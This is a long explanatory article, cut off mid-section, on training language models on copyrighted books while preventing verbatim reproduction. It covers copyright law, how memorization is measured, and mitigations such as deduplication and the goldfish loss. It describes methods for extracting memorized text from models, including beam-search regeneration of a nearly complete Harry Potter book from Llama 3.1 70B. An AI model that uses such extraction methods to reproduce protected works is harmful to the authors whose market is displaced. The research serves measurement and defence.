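# Training AI on copyrighted works while preventing verbatim reproduction: methods, evidence, law and ethics

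## What copyright protects and how a language model learns from text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of existing writing, much of it under copyright, such as novels, journalism, song lyrics and textbooks. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, most of them about whether the training was lawful.

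Part of the dispute concerns models that repeat their training text. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) compares several paragraphs produced by OpenAI's GPT-4 with the matching passage from a New York Times investigation of taxi medallions. Most sentences are identical, though the model's version has "yellow cabs" where the newspaper had "signature yellow cabs" and omits a short paragraph about city revenue. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over output of this kind.

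Developers have several ways to stop a model from reproducing its training text verbatim. Whether this changes the legal or ethical position depends on what a model learns from a text and which uses of that text copyright forbids.

### Next-token training

Language models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that work on numbers. Software therefore first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine what output a given input produces. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is gibberish.

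Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives "all" a probability of 44% and "the" 33%, with the rest spread over other words. To write, the program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Most systems pick with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

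Training uses the same predictions in a setting where somebody has already written the answer. At each position in a training text, the software checks how much probability the model gave to the token the author actually used. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token likelier. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, the average negative log-probability of each next token:

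$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, $N$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ is the model's weights. If the model gave the author's token a probability of 99%, that position adds about 0.01 to the sum. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 1% it adds 4.6. The loss is lowest when the model predicts every token in the text with near certainty.

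The training formula does not distinguish knowledge from phrasing. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained on the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf" learns a fact, because the adjustment makes "Virginia" more likely at that point. The model learns a little arithmetic in the same way from a sentence about the square root of 4. When the sentence comes from a novel, the same adjustment makes the novelist's next word more likely, and that word may be purely a choice of style.

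*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) gives two sentence openings that show how learning general patterns of English can gradually become memorizing a particular text. A sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* starts "There are few people in England", and one in a Lemony Snicket novel starts "There are few sights sadder". A model trained on both has to divide its probability after "There are few" between "people" and "sights", and so learns something general about English. A dozen words further into Austen's sentence, hardly any other text in the data begins the same way, so the surest way to lower the loss is to learn Austen's words.

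That second kind of learning becomes memorization when the weights encode a particular passage so strongly that the model can generate it. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is a good test because he wrote it to be grammatical but meaningless, so knowledge of the world wouldn't help anyone predict its ending. The Copyright Office cites researchers who tried it on Meta's Llama 3. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave every later word more than 90%.

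One training pass over a sentence is not usually enough for a model to reproduce it verbatim. In experiments at the Stanford AI Lab, models needed a fair number of repetitions in the training data before they could do so, and better models memorized more. To reproduce a long passage, a model must also give every correct token a very high probability, because the probabilities multiply. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* that a model giving each correct token a probability of 99.9% will reproduce 256 tokens without error about 77% of the time. At 95%, which is still high, the chance falls to about two in a million. A model can therefore predict a text well and still be very unlikely to reproduce a long passage of it, which makes it plausible to train on a book while suppressing its wording.

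AI companies often describe what their models learn as "patterns" or "statistical correlations". Cooper and Grimmelmann accept this description but argue that it doesn't settle anything, because a pattern can be as abstract as the structure of a fairy tale or so specific that it is the text itself.

### The basic rules of copyright

In the United States, a copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce, distribute, publicly perform and publicly display the work, and to prepare derivative works such as translations and abridgments. The right to reproduce matters most for training because training involves copying throughout.

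These rights cover expression only. Section 102(b) of the copyright statute, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes or illustrates it. The House committee report printed with the section adds that other people remain free to use the information a work reveals. Facts are also unprotected. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction, gives the example of names and addresses in a telephone directory. A model trained on a biography can therefore retain the subject's date of birth without retaining anything protected, but the text of the opening chapter is protected expression. AI companies rely heavily on this distinction. Meta, for example, told the Copyright Office that training serves to find language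 patterns across a broad body of text, without extracting what copyright protects.

To show infringement, an owner must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. The copy need not be exact, but an ordinary observer must find it substantially similar to the original in its protected expression. The number of words copied is a poor guide to the outcome. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast a court that found "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe the film's copyright with another that refused protection to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant". Similarity can also extend beyond wording to elements such as plot and character, which tests for matching strings cannot detect.

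Under the statute, any object is a copy if someone can perceive or reproduce the work from it, directly or with a machine, and it lasts for more than a transitory period. A film on a disc is therefore a copy, even though nobody can see the film by looking at the disc.

A defendant who has copied protected expression can still win by showing fair use, the defense in section 107 that permits some unlicensed copying. The burden of proof is on the defendant, and courts weigh four factors case by case:

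1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or different character from the original's, and whether it is commercial. Some also ask whether the defendant obtained the work lawfully.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Fiction and other highly creative writing gets stronger protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was. Copying a whole book tends to count against fair use, though courts consider whether the purpose required it, and the Copyright Office also considers how much of the work reaches the public.
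4. The effect on the work's market or value. Lost sales are the plainest harm. The Copyright Office also discusses lost licensing fees and market dilution, in which a flood of competing works depresses sales without copying anyone's expression.

Courts apply these factors to a particular use, and the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The Copyright Office therefore wants the different uses involved in building and deploying a model to be considered separately, in light of the overall purpose they serve.

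### Three places where a copy may exist

The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traces Anthropic's use of books from acquisition to finished product. The order came in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors against the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. It selected books from this library for training and made a working copy of each, then a cleaned copy without page numbers and headers, then a tokenized copy, which it copied repeatedly during training. Anthropic conceded that it could not practically estimate the total number of copies.

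All of these are training copies, which a developer makes when collecting data and feeding it to a model. Their existence is rarely disputed. Most of those who commented to the U.S. Copyright Office agreed, or did not contest, that gathering the data involves the right to reproduce. Deleting the files afterwards does not change this. There is some doubt about whether the fleeting copies held in computer memory while a batch of text passes through the model count, since courts have disagreed over how long a copy must last. This doubt matters little because there are so many durable copies.

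A second copy may exist in the model's weights, but this is disputed. Google told the Copyright Office that the model contains no copy of the training data. OpenAI described weights as long strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. The Office replied that if a model can produce a near-verbatim passage that was not in the prompt, the weights must contain that passage in some form. It compared the weights to a JPEG file, which stores a picture as coefficients of mathematical waves. On this view, which seems right as a description of the technology, the weights are a copy of only the works the model has memorized. Courts have disagreed. A German court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found the opposite about an image generator. Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026 that they knew of no US court that had confronted the question.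 *Bartz* did not resolve it because the judge assumed, as the plaintiffs contended, that each trained model kept "compressed" copies of their books.

The last possible copy is the output. Computer scientists call it regurgitation when a model outputs memorized text, and extraction when someone has deliberately prompted or tested the model to get that text. Regurgitation may be lawful, since the text may be in the public domain or the developer may have a license, but it is the copy that a reader could use in place of the original. No such copy was at issue in *Bartz*, where Anthropic ran filters between the model and its users, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their work.

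### If nothing comes out

If a developer keeps protected wording out of every answer, how much of the legal and ethical case remains against the copies made for training and any copy the weights hold?

Under US law, developers still need a defense for the copies they make in training. The reproduction right has no exception for copies that readers never see, so keeping copied text out of the output can help developers only through fair use, though it may help a good deal there. One theory, set out in Lawfare, treats training as a "non-expressive" use: the developer copies works to extract facts and statistics that nobody owns, and conveys no author's expression to an audience. The theory requires that the model not reproduce the training text, and copyright scholars disagree about whether it succeeds even then. The ethical objections depend less on the output. The Association of American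 Publishers told the Copyright Office that unlicensed training compels authors to subsidize their own competition, and authors could have that grievance even if the model never repeated a sentence.

Whether the weights contain a copy of a work depends on how the developer prevented verbatim output. Hans and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on the first chapter of *Harry Potter* a hundred times. After ordinary training, the model continued the book's opening with J. K. Rowling's text. When they instead left about a quarter of the tokens out of the loss, so that the model wasn't trained to predict them, its continuation differed from the book. This is suppression in training, which changes the data or the objective so that the model memorizes less exact wording.

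Another developer might keep the ordinarily trained model and check its answers against the text of the novel, blocking any that match. This is suppression after training, which also includes teaching a model to refuse and adjusting its weights later to make it "forget". A user who typed in the opening line would get no chapter from either developer. But the first has tried to leave no copy in the weights, while the second may have left one there and hidden it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, though they acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. Google shows searchers only snippets and permanently withholds one page in ten, but its database holds scans of every page, including the withheld ones.

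Hans and colleagues think developers should prevent memorization during training and use later fixes only for minor corrections. The choice matters when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. An output filter is separate software, so users can run the model without it.

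## How much training text models memorize and how it is measured

### The prefix test

Researchers usually test whether a model has memorized a passage by giving it the beginning and seeing whether it writes the rest. They take a sequence from the training data, typically 100 tokens long, and use the first 50 tokens, the prefix, as the prompt. The model continues the text by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. If the next 50 tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as extracted. When AI companies release a model, they often publish the share of sampled passages that were extracted this way.

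A passage can fail this test even though an ordinary user might well see it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model with 12 billion weights. For 36 tokens, the model's top-ranked token matched the original. The model ranked the original's 37th token second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the output never returned to the original text. When the program instead picked each token at random from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix. Someone who tried six times would more likely than not have seen it at least once.

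Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability. If $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the tokens of the true suffix, the chance that the model generates exactly that suffix in one attempt is

$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

Nobody has to generate any text to find $q$, because running the model once over the original passage gives every probability in the product. The chance of missing the passage in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-q)^n$, so the number of attempts needed to see it at least once with probability $p$ is

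$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95. A 50-token passage then has a probability of about 0.077, and 29 attempts give a 90% chance that the model produces it at least once. At 0.7 per token, the model still predicts the author's wording well, but the passage has a probability of about 2 in 100 million, and a 90% chance would require almost 130 million attempts.

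### Whole books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the probabilistic test to entire books. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies have used for training. They drew half the titles at random. The other half included popular books, obscure books and works by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit over Meta's Llama models.

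For each book, they moved a 100-token window through the text ten characters at a time, which meant about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a suffix as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They computed each book's coverage as the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

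Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model with the highest coverage overall, had memorized less than 2% of most books. But it had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, essentially all of George Orwell's *1984* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Its coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, was below 0.4%. Models of similar size also differed greatly on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 4% in the Chinese model DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% in another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5 72B.

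An average over the training data hides all of this. Llama 3.1 70B passed the test on only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and AI companies cite similarly low averages when they call memorization a rare bug. The average is accurate, but it is a poor guide to how much of any particular author's book a model has memorized.

The test prompts the model with real text from the book each time, so high coverage does not by itself mean that anyone could extract the whole book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from its opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and returns the most likely one overall, and fed the model's own output back to it 50 tokens at a time. Their only other help was to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. Llama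 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in details such as spacing and capitalization. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

They also checked the test for false positives. On books published in 2025, after Meta finished collecting data for Llama 3.1, the test picked up only copyright notices and popular quotations. They ran it too on Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data contained no complete copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 could complete only widely copied passages that Coates quotes, such as verses from the King James Bible.

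### How much a model can hold

A model cannot memorize everything in its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the limit by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random data has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. The researchers measured this improvement as the number of bits by which the trained model could compress the data.

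The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter at twice the precision raised the figure only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8. When the researchers switched to real text, models memorized individual passages until they reached this capacity. With more data, they retained less about each passage and began to learn patterns that also helped with new text.

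If the same figure holds for Llama 3.1 70B, the model can store about 250 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than a fiftieth of a bit per token. The model would therefore be too small to contain its training data as a whole.

The argument fails for a single book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, which at eight bits each, without compression, would take up less than 0.001% of that capacity. The limit applies to the total and doesn't restrict how the space is divided, so a model could still have memorized a few hundred famous books and almost nothing else.

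The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most 20 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with a different setup, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits for factual knowledge. The argument about single books still fails with these lower estimates, because even at 0.8 bits, *Gatsby* would need only about 0.004% of Llama 3.1 70B's capacity.

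Morris and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their tests on real text with all duplicates removed. Once the dataset was large enough, models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore attribute all the remaining successes to general skill at prediction. This is good evidence about text that appears once in a very large dataset, but it may not apply to a famous novel, which is likely to appear many times in different editions, excerpts and quotations.

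### What makes a model memorize a text

In an ordinary model, it is hard to tell whether a sentence was memorized because the data repeated it or because it was easy to predict. To avoid this problem, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted texts in the training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into this text, and chose at random how many times each would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256).

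Memorization increased with the number of copies, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorize a text. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, an effect the researchers call dilution. Knowing that a book appears 16 times in a training set is therefore not enough to predict how well the model will remember it.

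In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested much longer passages. They trained models of three sizes on 83 billion tokens, including segments of public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. The models saw each segment between 1 and 128 times, with 500 segments at each level of repetition. The table gives the longest exact continuation, in tokens, that each model produced when given the first 50 tokens of any segment.

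| Times seen in training | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 |
| 16 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 32 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| 64 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| 128 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Below eight repetitions, no model reproduced even 50 tokens. These are the best results at each level, and in the smaller models they come from only a few segments. At 128 repetitions, three segments reached 8,000 tokens in the middle-sized model, compared with 248 segments in the largest.

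Training on the same dataset several times has a similar effect to leaving duplicates in it, because each pass repeats every text. In the experiment by Hans and colleagues, the model that learned the opening chapter of *Harry Potter* had been trained on it a hundred times. Developers can reduce this repetition by making fewer passes and deleting duplicates, but near-duplicates are harder to find. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers planted sequences in the training data and then tested whether the model had been trained on them. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test. One copy of a sequence gave a score of 0.59, and ten identical copies gave 0.90. When the researchers replaced about a third of the tokens in the copies, the score was still 0.68. A program that deletes only exact duplicates would leave such copies in place.

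Memorization also depends on when in training a model sees a text. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread over the whole run. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that much of the memorization in the Pythia models happens early. The two results are compatible if models memorize early but forget what they don't see again.

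The training objective also affects how much a model memorizes. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two models of the same size on the same texts. One learned in the usual way, from left to right, while the other learned to fill gaps from documents in which a middle section had often been moved to the end. They then tested 32-token passages with the same 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for books. The ordinary model could produce 3,279 of them and the gap-filling model 2,230, although the two did almost equally well on general tasks. But among passages from texts that the models had seen 128 times, the gap-filling model reproduced more.

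Repetition alone does not explain which texts a model memorizes or seems to memorize. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) finds that during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, a passage's overlap with other text in the data also affects whether the model memorizes it. According to *Position* (2026), a paper calling for closer study of how models change during training, some texts that a model seems to have memorized after one exposure are templates or common patterns that it can reconstruct.

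Wei and colleagues planted passages from popular and unpopular Gutenberg books in training data, expecting models to memorize the popular ones better because so much other writing discusses them. With the number of copies held equal, they found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger. This suggests that models memorize *Harry Potter* so well mainly because its text appears so often, though nobody outside Meta can count the copies in Llama's data. It is also unclear why Llama 3 memorized more of the books that Cooper and colleagues tested than Llama 2 did at similar sizes. Meta trained Llama 3 on several times as much text, and dilution alone would have made it memorize less.

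### What an exact match misses

The standard test doesn't count a continuation as memorized if even one token differs from the original, though such a small change rarely matters for copyright. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how much near-verbatim text the test misses. They counted a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if five or fewer insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. There are too many such variants to check one by one, so they used a form of beam search to find the most likely continuations and added up the probabilities of those that were close enough. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of near-verbatim extraction, because the search can miss some variants.

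For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text but at least a 72% chance of producing near-verbatim text. With Llama 2 70B, the test for near-verbatim text found 1,606 passages of the novel that the test for exact text had missed. Most of them had no chance of being produced exactly as written. Often the model had only changed the spacing around a dash or used a different spelling.

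The measured extraction rate depends on the test. On Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, the traditional greedy test gave a rate of 0.61%. Computing probabilities raised this to 1.42%, and allowing near-verbatim matches raised it to 2.57%. The gap between the exact and near-verbatim rates also grew with model size, so a developer who relies on exact matches will underestimate memorization most in its largest models.

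A test can also miss memorized text because of the prompt it uses. Llama 3.1 70B could produce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Xu and colleagues found that their models recalled a passage best when the prompt began where the training segment had begun, and that recall dropped sharply when the prompt started even slightly later. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the text is absent from the weights.

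Tests that compare wording cannot detect paraphrases. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many rewordings of the same biographies, never repeating a version. Those models could still supply the personal details when asked in new ways. Given only a name, the larger one did this better than a model trained on exact copies. A developer may want a model to retain biographical facts this way, but a model could also retain the detailed plot of a novel.

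### Text a model can complete without memorizing it

The opposite error is to treat every correct completion as memorized. A model that continues a list of Roman numerals may be following the pattern rather than reproducing a memorized list. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected the 50-token sequences it could complete, deleted them from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted sequences.

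This result undermines extraction as evidence less than it may appear to. When the researchers searched the training data for a sample of the surviving sequences, they found near-duplicates of every one. When they deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, only about 1% of the sequences survived, mostly simple patterns. In their experiments, the model had usually seen the passage in a slightly different form. If a developer removes a book from its dataset but misses excerpts and variant editions, the model may still reproduce parts of the book.

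Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, separate memorization from ordinary prediction by running the same test on training text and on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. They count only the extra success on training text as memorization. For OLMo 2 32B, they compared Wikipedia passages from before and after the training data cutoff. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so ordinary prediction could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the older passages and almost none of the newer ones. A match is therefore good evidence of memorization only when it is long.

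For books, the researchers compared each title with a later one by the same author. The baseline for *The Hunger Games*, for instance, was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after Llama 3.1. They removed quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and looked for the most predictable passage that remained. In Llama 3.1 70B, even the most predictable 50-token passages in the unseen books had probabilities of $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. If a passage from a training book exceeds this baseline, the author's style and subject can't fully explain its probability, even if that probability is far below the earlier study's 0.1% threshold.

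By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Most of that text would never appear in practice. A program making a thousand attempts per second would need almost seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$. Cooper and colleagues therefore call text extractable only if it exceeds the baseline and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of the novel is extractable verbatim and 18.7% near-verbatim.

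## Training methods that keep the content and suppress the wording

Models memorize text mainly because it appears repeatedly in their training data. A developer who wants a model to learn from a biography without being able to recite it can therefore remove the repetitions or change what the model learns from each one.

### Deleting repeated text

Deduplication is the simpler approach. Before training, software searches the data for repeated text and deletes the extra copies. Xu and colleagues summarize two studies from 2022 in which deduplication substantially reduced memorization and made extraction attacks less successful, without harming the model's performance on other tasks. But it requires access to the training data, as *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) points out, so it can't help someone who has only the finished model.

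Slightly different copies are hard to detect. In the experiment with planted sequences in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, changing four of the roughly one hundred tokens in each copy barely reduced memorization. Changing four to eight tokens would hide the copies from even a strict search for matching sequences. A developer can loosen the definition of a match, but loosening it too far means deleting texts that merely share a quotation or a stock phrase.

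Deduplication can also make a model worse, because repetition is sometimes useful. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on web text mixed with a small number of children's stories. Models that saw the stories repeatedly became better at predicting new stories than models that saw each story once. A developer may therefore repeat a small, valuable source on purpose, and would then want a method that prevents verbatim reproduction despite the repetition.

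### The goldfish loss

The goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the duplicates in the data and changes the training objective. In ordinary training, every token in a text counts towards the loss. With the goldfish loss, the software leaves out about one token in $k$. The model still reads the missing token as context when it predicts later ones, but training never pushes the weights towards producing that token at that point:

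$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

Here $G_i$ is 1 if the loss includes token $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $|G|$ is the number of included tokens. If every $G_i$ is 1, this is the ordinary loss.

Hans and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of *Harry Potter*, setting $k$ to 4 and skipping every fourth token. In the sentence that calls the Dursleys "perfectly normal, thank you very much", training skips "thank" and the full stop. The model learns to write "you" after "thank", but it never learns from this sentence to write "thank" after "normal,". When it generates text, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original.

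Skipping tokens during training only works if the software skips the same ones each time a passage appears. If it chose new ones at random on every pass, a model that was given the passage a hundred times would eventually train on all of its tokens. Skipping every fourth token, counted from the start of a training sequence, doesn't work either, because a news article may appear on many websites with headers of different lengths, so different tokens would be skipped in different copies.

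Hans and colleagues therefore use the preceding tokens to determine which tokens to skip. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. For each position, the software feeds the previous $h$ tokens into a hash function with outputs between 0 and 1, and skips the next token if the result is below $1/k$. Wherever the same $h$ tokens appear, the software therefore makes the same choice to skip or keep the token after them.

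The choice of $h$ is a compromise. If $h$ were 7, the model might never learn that "Power" follows "the Los Angeles Department of Water and". With a large $h$, changing a single word alters the hash at many later positions. Hans and colleagues chose 13, reasoning that sequences of that length rarely recur by chance and that there is little reason for a model to memorize them.

### What the skipped tokens protect

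With $k = 4$, training skips about 64 tokens of a 256-token passage. If the model has memorized the other 192 perfectly and predicts each skipped token correctly with probability $q$, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is $q^{64}$. That is about 5 in $10^{20}$ when $q$ is 0.5 and about 1 in 850 when $q$ is 0.9. In the second case, someone who tried 2,000 times would probably see the passage. The protection therefore depends heavily on how predictable the author's words are.

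The chance of verbatim reproduction also depends on the passage's length. A 50-token passage, the usual length in extraction tests, has only about 12 skipped tokens. At $q = 0.9$ the model would reproduce it 28% of the time, far above the 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for books. At $q = 0.5$ it would do so about once in 4,000 attempts, which is below the threshold.

These figures count only exact reproduction, which is a lenient test for the developer. The model has trained on three quarters of the tokens. If it returned to the original after each wrong guess, then at $q = 0.9$ it would get about six tokens wrong and 250 right, and any reader would recognize the passage. Even at $q = 0.5$, seven in eight tokens would match the original.

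In practice, models often fail to return to the original text after a skipped token. Hans and colleagues tested a model trained with $k = 4$ on 2,000 documents it had seen 50 times each. In 81% of them, the model's output first departed from the original at a skipped token, and most outputs did not get past the first gap. But someone with access to the model's probabilities can try several candidates at each gap. In a beam search with 30 candidates, the model trained with $k = 3$ still resisted extraction, but at larger values of $k$ the search recovered increasingly more text than greedy decoding did.

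### Tests of the goldfish loss

Hans and colleagues first tried to make a model memorize as much as possible by training Meta's pretrained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each. The model reproduced 84 of the articles verbatim after ordinary training and none after training with the goldfish loss at $k = 4$. The sequences of words it shared with the articles were still about twice as long as those shared by a model that had never seen them, although the words in these sequences were not always next to each other.

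They then trained models with 1.1 billion weights from scratch on 20 billion tokens, which is closer to normal practice. They mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages into this data, repeating each one 50 times. They measured copying with Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's output and the original passage, then divides its length by that of the original, so a perfect copy scores 1. For $k = 3$ and $k = 4$, most scores fell in the same range as those of a model that had never trained on the passages.

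Xu and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with the Gutenberg books and the three model sizes described in the previous section. They skipped far fewer tokens (2%, $k = 50$) and used a longer hash window ($h = 50$). After 128 exposures, their ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most test passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Unrelated passages score about 0.18, so the reduction was large but incomplete, and scores still tended to rise with model size and repetition.

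The goldfish loss cannot undo earlier memorization. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports continued training of models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia text, with half of the tokens left out of the loss. Exact matches fell to about the level for held-out text. In the larger model they rose slightly as training went on, probably because it had already memorized some of the skipped tokens during its original training. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model with the goldfish loss has the same problem.

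Fine-tuning with the goldfish loss can still leave some memorization. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes tests on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The goldfish loss reduced memorization less on its own than when combined with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The difference was clearest when the fine-tuning data contained duplicates.

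### Apertus

Apertus 8B and 70B, released in September 2025 by a group of Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, are the largest models trained from scratch with a goldfish loss that have a published memorization test. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training them on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in more than 1,800 languages. They removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if the owners opted out after the page was collected. They used the same settings as Xu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus.

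To test memorization, researchers inserted passages from public-domain Gutenberg books into the training data up to 128 times. They then prompted the models with 50 to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. The average Rouge-L score stayed at about 0.18 at every level of repetition, the same as for books the models had not seen.

A low score can be misleading if the model writes badly. With greedy decoding, the Apertus models tended to fall into repetitive loops, which don't match the books. Repeating the test with random sampling produced text about as varied as the books, and the scores remained at the baseline.

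The skipped tokens may not fully explain this impressive result. At $k = 50$, they are on average 50 tokens apart, so a model that had memorized everything between them would often match a book for dozens of tokens before making an error. In the Apertus test, the longest unbroken match averaged only about 1% of the passage, or around six tokens, even after 128 exposures, so the models had apparently not memorized the text between the skipped tokens either.

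Dilution is a likely reason, since Apertus trained on about 180 times as much text as the models of Xu and colleagues. But Xu and colleagues, extrapolating from their much smaller training runs, suggest that an ordinary model with 70 billion weights might memorize a passage after two or three exposures. Training a second model of that size on Apertus's data with the ordinary loss would show how much the goldfish loss contributed, but it would cost as much as training Apertus did.

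In October 2026 the project released a new version with image and audio input. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report training the original models on 2 to 4 trillion more tokens with the same goldfish settings, which they also applied to image and audio tokens. They cite the earlier research as evidence that this prevents verbatim memorization.

### When the same passage appears in different versions

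Of the 10,672 Gutenberg passages in the Apertus test, 22 had Rouge-L scores of 0.7 or more. All 22 came from works such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible, which appear many times elsewhere in the training data.

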